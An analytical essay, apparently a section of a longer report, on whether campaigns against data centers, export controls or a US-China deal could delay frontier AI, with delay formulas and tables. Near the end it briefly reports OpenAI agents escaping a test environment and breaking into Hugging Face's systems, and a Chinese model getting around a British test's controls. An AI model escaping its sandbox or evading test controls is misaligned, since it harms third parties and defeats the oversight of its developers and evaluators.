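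| Step | Main suppliers | Who could refuse | Can local campaigners reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-printing machines | ASML | Dutch government, through export licenses | Hardly |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwanese national and local authorities | Only in Taiwan |
| Chip design and sale | Nvidia and four others | US government, for exports | Only through national politics |
| Data centers | Five large owners and many smaller ones | Zoning boards, utilities, state regulators, courts | Yes |
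| Training a model | Five American laboratories, several Chinese ones | The companies themselves | Only through staff, customers or a new law |

Local campaigners therefore have the most influence over where data centers are built, which is the step with the most alternatives. The United States has thousands of counties, whereas only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Even xAI's Colossus 2 data center would hold only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 if chip sales kept growing at their recent rate.

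Chip factories need land too, so local opposition can affect them. In October 2023 TSMC gave up a planned factory at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents protested against losing their property. It later chose Taichung for the same generation of chips. A campaign that won over a national government could do much more, because the US government already decides which countries may buy advanced chips, though it has used that power to slow China rather than American developers.

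### How developers can get around a blocked site

A developer that loses one site can build at another, and its users may not notice. European supermarkets had to import the soybeans their own farmers didn't grow, but a model's answers can cross an ocean by cable in a fraction of a second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* points out that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because companies rent out much of the capacity through the cloud.

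Moving takes time, though, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. A company that starts again from bare land may lose most of those two years, one with other sites under construction loses less, and one that can rent loses the least. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Renting lets the developer with the most urgent need take capacity from somebody else, but it doesn't add to the world's compute.

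American companies can also still build abroad. In November 2026 the US government began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The requirement exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American developer that meets too much opposition in Virginia could therefore send its chips to Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could buy them.

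A moratorium on new data centers wouldn't stop companies from getting more compute out of existing ones by replacing the chips. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. If that is true in practice, a company that upgraded could get several times the compute from the same grid connection.

When compute is short, a developer can also protect its next model by cutting the compute that serves customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference, which means running finished models for users. If it lost a fifth of its total compute and took the whole loss from inference, inference would fall by two fifths, from 50 percent of the original total to 30. The company would have to ration its products or raise prices, and it would have less revenue to spend on chips later, but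 the next model needn't be late.

The five laboratories can also outbid other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising systems, scientific models and other uses. A campaign that reduced total supply would probably hurt those users first, but their share is shrinking. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent between them and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. A worldwide shortage would then directly affect the leading laboratories.

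Better algorithms also reduce the need for compute. Estimates for training vary, but a common one is a threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though some of that drop came from cheaper chips and competition.

Finally, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on a scale that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Anyone with enough chips can keep running copies of them, whatever a regulator decides later. So campaigners have a few months to stop a new capability from spreading, and after that they can only try to delay the next one. (Open-weight models need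 large training runs too, so a real shortage of compute would slow their successors.)

### How long a loss of compute lasts

Suppose compute grows g-fold each year and campaigns remove a fraction f of it once. To get back to where it would have been, compute has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which takes:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 4, compute doubles every six months, so losing half of it causes a six-month delay, and losing 20 percent causes a delay of about two months.

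The right value of g depends on the question. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute grew faster because the leading developers used a rising share of the chips and trained for longer.

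| Yearly growth | Delay from losing 5% | Delay from losing 20% | Delay from losing 50% | Loss needed for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (all chips sold) | 0.7 months | 2.9 months | 9.1 months | 60% |
| 4× | 0.4 months | 1.9 months | 6.0 months | 75% |
| 5× (frontier training) | 0.4 months | 1.7 months | 5.2 months | 80% |
| 6× | 0.3 months | 1.5 months | 4.6 months | 83% |

The last column is discouraging for campaigners. If training compute grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch's central estimate, a single loss has to remove four fifths of all compute to delay the frontier by one year. Local opposition in 2026 cost developers perhaps 6.5 percent of a year's investment, according to the higher of two rough estimates. Even if that meant 6.5 percent less compute, the delay would be about two weeks at fivefold growth and four weeks at the slower growth rate for all chips.

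A campaign that slows growth itself can do more. If compute was due to reach some level in T years and its yearly growth falls from g to h:

delay in years = T × (ln(g)/ln(h) − 1)

If annual growth falls from fourfold to threefold, the level that was due in three years arrives about nine months late. Starting from Epoch's fivefold rate, a fall to fourfold causes a delay of just under six months, and a fall to threefold causes a delay of almost 17 months. The delay is proportional to the original wait, so levels due later are delayed longer.

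Slowing growth is harder than this suggests. If annual growth falls from fourfold to threefold, developers have 25 percent less compute than planned after one year, 44 percent less after two and 58 percent less after three. Blocking a fixed share of new capacity wouldn't achieve that. If opponents block 10 percent each year, the total stays about 10 percent below plan but grows as fast as before, and at fourfold growth the delay stays at about four weeks. To reduce the growth rate, they would have to block a larger share each year than the year before, or cut developers' income enough that they could afford fewer chips.

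### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is that blocking a data center doesn't necessarily remove compute. If TSMC can't make enough chips, the ones meant for a blocked data center go into another building, and f is close to zero. If power is scarce, there may be nowhere else to run the chips, and f is much closer to the share of capacity that opponents blocked. Developers in 2026 complained about both shortages.

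The formula also treats the industry's compute as one pool. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a single campus in Indiana, some 40 percent of its estimated total. Losing that campus would have set the company back by roughly four months, assuming fivefold annual growth in compute, unless it could rent a replacement. The loss would have done little to delay the frontier, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had more compute than Anthropic.

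Better algorithms shorten the delays in the table. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year while compute grows fivefold, the effect is the same as compute growing 15-fold. Losing half the compute then delays progress by about three months instead of five. The delay may be longer than that, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and other research rather than for final training runs.

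Slower growth in training compute would lengthen the delays, and there are two good reasons to expect it. The first is that developers can't keep lengthening their training runs. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than nine months don't make economic sense. Developers may reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and losing half the compute would delay developers by six and a half months. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once.

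The other reason is the amount of money required. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, that spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep quadrupling. If their compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, losing half of it would set them back about 20 months. The same campaign could therefore cause several times as much delay in a mature, slow-growing industry as in 2026.

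More compute doesn't improve models at a fixed rate, so delaying compute by a month wouldn't necessarily delay what AI can do by a month. The fivefold estimate is also less certain for the newest models, because the leading companies have published little about their training since early 2025.

### Export controls as a test

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are far stronger than anything campaigners have achieved against data centers, because the government has influence over nearly every step of the chip supply chain. They are the best available evidence of how much a shortage of compute slows a determined developer.

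Export controls have caused a shortage of AI chips in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's most powerful chip performs about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping four years earlier. Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, and the controls keep its manufacturer from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

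Chinese developers got around the controls, much as American developers turn to other counties. Smugglers brought in an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, which implies a national total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, little more than OpenAI alone used. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, which was still generally legal in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

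The US government took four years to act broadly against that second route. The export-control agency then announced a rule to keep companies from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries (BIS 2026). Since November 19, data centers have needed a license to provide "significant" compute from controlled chips to Chinese-owned companies.

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Yet Chinese models have been only seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months (Epoch AI). If compute grows fivefold a year, the delay formula puts a country with a seventh of the compute almost 15 months behind. If better algorithms also cut the compute Chinese developers need by a factor of three each year, the predicted delay falls to about nine months, reasonably close to the actual gap. The agreement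 is partly luck, since national totals don't show how much compute each laboratory had, but it suggests that the formula overestimates the delay when it ignores algorithms.

The export controls didn't cause the whole seven-month gap. American companies were already ahead in 2022, and they have had far more money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. In written testimony to a House committee, the researcher Kyle Chan blamed the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories on both export controls and limited capital. If the controls account for half the gap, they have delayed Chinese models by three or four months so far.

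The delay may grow. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that limits on renting and building capacity would inevitably affect training, and that the company's next model might take longer (TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026)). He added that Tencent was getting more out of its compute every year. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expected tighter restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), written before the rental rule, argues that controls on hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI further.

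The Chinese figures probably understate how long the frontier would be delayed if the leading American laboratories lost the same share of their compute. China was following a leader, so its laboratories could see which products worked, read American research and learn from the answers of American models. That fits the argument from industrial clusters that copying is much easier than inventing. The leading American laboratories would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

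## Would competition between the United States and China cancel a delay?

If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would sooner or later have nobody left to copy. Many opponents of slowing AI doubt that this would hold China back for long. Their argument has three premises:

1. The American and Chinese governments both think AI will decide which of them is more powerful.
2. Neither will slow down because the other does.
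3. If one slows down, the other soon takes the lead.

It follows that a campaign in one country can change who builds the most capable AI, but not when it is built. In practice, the campaign would be in the United States, because the Chinese government tolerates little independent protest. The argument applies Dafoe's mechanism to two states and predicts displacement from one to the other. Whether its third premise holds depends on the size of the American lead.

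### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, is still the most useful figure because it measures the gap in time. Measures from 2026 conflict on whether the gap is closing. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6 percent worse than American ones in June, compared with 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Nobody can reliably convert that difference in scores into months. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Moonshot chose which results to publish,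 so the real gap was probably wider than they suggest.

By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Compute is the best reason to expect the gap to last. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). All these estimates of the gap use released models, so they miss any lead a laboratory has in unreleased ones.

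Seven months is shorter than most halts that campaigners have won. New York's pause on data center permits can last a year, and Europe's halt on genetically modified crops lasted more than five years.

### Pauses shorter and longer than the gap

Suppose American laboratories are due to reach a new capability in six months and Chinese laboratories in 13. A campaign then persuades Congress to pause all American work on it, while the Chinese laboratories continue at their usual pace.

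| American pause | United States gets there | China gets there | Worldwide delay | Who leads afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 13 | None | United States, by 7 months |
| 3 months | Month 9 | Month 13 | 3 months | United States, by 4 months |
| 12 months | Month 18 | Month 13 | 7 months | China, by 5 months |

The three-month pause delays the capability everywhere by its full length, because nobody else is ready to take over. The 12-month pause delays it by only seven months. The last five months of the pause cost the United States its lead without delaying the technology any further. In general:

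worldwide delay = the length of the pause or the length of the gap, whichever is shorter

In this example, competition limits the delay to the length of the gap rather than cancelling it. That limit would be between four and 14 months, using Epoch AI's range.

If American laboratories slow down instead of stopping, their lead lasts longer:

time until the lead is gone = gap / (1 − American pace as a share of normal)

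At half speed a seven-month lead lasts 14 months, and at three-quarters speed it lasts 28.

Local opposition to data centers in 2026 probably delayed frontier models by a few weeks at most, which is far less than the gap between the United States and China. The race argument is therefore a weak objection to campaigns of this size. It is a much stronger objection to a long national halt, such as the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

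The example simplifies in two ways that have opposite effects. It assumes that Chinese laboratories wouldn't slow down once they had less American work to learn from. If their pace fell to three quarters of normal, they would need more than nine months to catch up. The example also treats each pause as the first, but a country that has used three months of a seven-month lead has only four left for the next pause, unless it widens its lead again in between.

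### Do both governments think AI is decisive?

American officials treat AI as a contest with China. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

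China's aims are less clear. The introduction to a translation of Di's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts America's pursuit of superintelligence with the Chinese leadership's apparent preference for putting AI to practical use. Chinese companies have larger ambitions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea."

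The first premise is therefore well established for the United States but only partly established for China. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories has less reason to rush into the lead when its rival stops. Its companies might still try to take the lead unless the government restrains them.

### Will neither government wait?

On September 26, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes." Three days later the White House obtained a voluntary safety commitment from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects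 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trump softened a little the next day, saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails." Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. jacquesthibs notes that China's official record of the meeting gives little more detail. Neither agreement would slow the development of AI models.

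Officials in Beijing sound more worried about AI but no more willing to slow down. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing dismissed American calls for slower development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion is understandable, since the United States is ahead and already restricts China's access to chips.

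China is nevertheless writing safety rules. In 2024 its internet regulator oversaw a framework that said future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. The Straits Times describes both documents in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

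On November 3, China's planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for models from development to use. It also promised transition periods and "sandboxes," where companies can experiment under looser supervision (ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026)). China still had no national AI law then, according to the business magazine Caixin. The new rules might delay some Chinese releases, but the agency announced no limit on how capable a model may become.

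The most striking warning came on November 16 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI improvement, AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. The journal repeated the passage in an extract on November 27.

The essay doesn't call for slowing down. It criticizes repeated one-sided export controls, and Qiushi's list of remedies proposes starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

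Grace's objection to the race argument works only if leaders believe that AI could harm their own country, so the warning in Qiushi still matters. It is evidence that the Party's official press now takes the danger seriously, but not that China's leaders would give up any capability because of it.

The second premise is therefore a good description of both governments' policies in late 2026. It is weaker as a prediction, because neither government has had to decide what to do after its rival stopped.

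### The 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the American government stopped one of the country's leading AI companies from offering its best products. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

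Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all its customers. It then added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and the department lifted the controls on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (DW).

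The episode showed that a single department could halt a product worldwide with one letter, without a new law or a public hearing. A senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global). Campaigners had tried for two years to get something as powerful from California's legislature and failed.

It is also evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a government that wants to win never slows its own companies. But the withdrawal reduced the American lead only slightly. It lasted less than a tenth of the seven months by which Epoch AI estimates the United States is ahead, and it affected deployment far more than development. Anthropic could keep working on new models, though the limits on its foreign staff may have slowed that work.

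Almost none of this delay can be attributed to campaigners, because the government would very probably have sent the same letter if nobody had ever protested against AI. Anthropic said the order cited national security authorities, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Export controls also exist to keep technology from foreigners, so the order was partly a competitive move.

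A president could later use the same power to help a campaign. Campaigners would then have to persuade an administration instead of a majority in Congress. They could also quickly lose what they won, since the official who signs such an order can withdraw it 18 days later.

### Slowing down together

If both countries slow down, the gap between them no longer limits the delay. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a world where superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) could arrive around 2030. The United States and China instead hold it back until 2040 with a deal that each side can verify (Timewell). That delay of about ten years is some 17 times what the United States could achieve by pausing alone with a seven-month lead.

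Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, presents Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The group thinks people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). It therefore shares the inevitability view that the technology will arrive and the restraint view that people can affect when. In the document's subtitle, the group calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of. One alternative the group sketches is sabotaging China's AI program.

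Compute is so concentrated that inspectors could check such a deal more easily than many arms treaties, though sales records alone would miss smuggled chips.

Better algorithms would also make small violations more dangerous over time. Suppose a government hides a tenth of the compute needed to train a frontier model. If algorithms cut the compute required to a third each year:

time until the hidden chips are enough = ln(10) / ln(3) = 2.1 years

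A ten-year deal would therefore have to tighten its limits on compute every year or also slow research on algorithms, which can be done on laptops and in notebooks that are much harder to inspect than data centers.

Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), and their governments planned another round of talks for November. Researchers outside government have also been meeting. Tsinghua University's CISS, a center for security studies, describes a project in which each side published reports on AI terms to reduce misunderstandings. Shared terms would help in writing a treaty, but they aren't evidence that either side wants one.

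Campaigners could make a deal between the two countries more likely, though they can't negotiate it or inspect data centers themselves. PauseAI, a volunteer movement with chapters in 15 countries, wants an international pause on the most powerful systems until people can control them safely (Shaastra, *Pause before you leap*, 2026). The most useful model for PauseAI may be the campaign that helped get the 1963 nuclear test ban through the Senate. The landmine campaigners' strategy of seeking a treaty without the great powers wouldn't work here, because those powers build nearly all frontier AI.

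Public pressure could also make an American offer more credible. Chinese negotiators have good reason to doubt a promise that the next president could cancel, and a large movement would make canceling it harder. Campaigners can avoid much of the objection that China would pull ahead by asking the United States to promise to slow down only if China does. The marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 asked AI companies for a similar promise.

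Slightly raising the chance of a US-China deal could delay AI as much as hundreds of zoning disputes. If campaigns raised the probability of a ten-year joint slowdown by one percentage point, the expected delay from campaigning would be 0.01 × 10 years, or about five weeks. That is slightly more than the delay to frontier models that all the local opposition of 2026 is likely to cause. Nobody knows whether campaigns could raise the probability that much, and a campaign that made Beijing more suspicious could lower it.

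### Replies from both sides

People who expect rivalry to prevail can argue that a government might secretly break a deal, build a far superior AI, and gain an advantage its rival could never make up. If each side fears this, both may prefer an open race to a deal they can't fully check.

They can also object that months are a good measure of the gap only while progress is steady. Suppose AI begins to do much of the research and progress becomes four times as fast. A three-month pause would then give up as much progress as a one-year pause would have before, so a government that could accept a three-month pause in 2026 might later be unwilling to accept even three weeks.

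An accident might also stop AI development in only one country. The Washington think tank CNAS warned in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) that public backlash after an AI disaster could leave the United States trailing its competitors. The events of summer 2026 don't support this so far, since both countries had an alarming incident involving one of their own models and neither stopped development. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British test.

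On the other side, Alvin Wang Graylin, a former executive of the electronics company HTC, says the belief that China won't slow down if the United States does is one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*). Nobody has tested Graylin's claim, but it is plausible because Chinese laboratories have less compute and have relied partly on American research. Some prominent Chinese scientists also want caution. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than sorry," Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues for making safety the top priority.

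Skeptics of the race argument can add that the United States could slow China while slowing itself. If chip controls cut the Chinese pace in half, an American pause could last 14 months instead of seven before China caught up. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind," which would make slowing China easier.

But such controls make a joint slowdown less likely. Washington announced its latest chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that they could strain relations. The restrictions also give Beijing a reason to keep treating American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.
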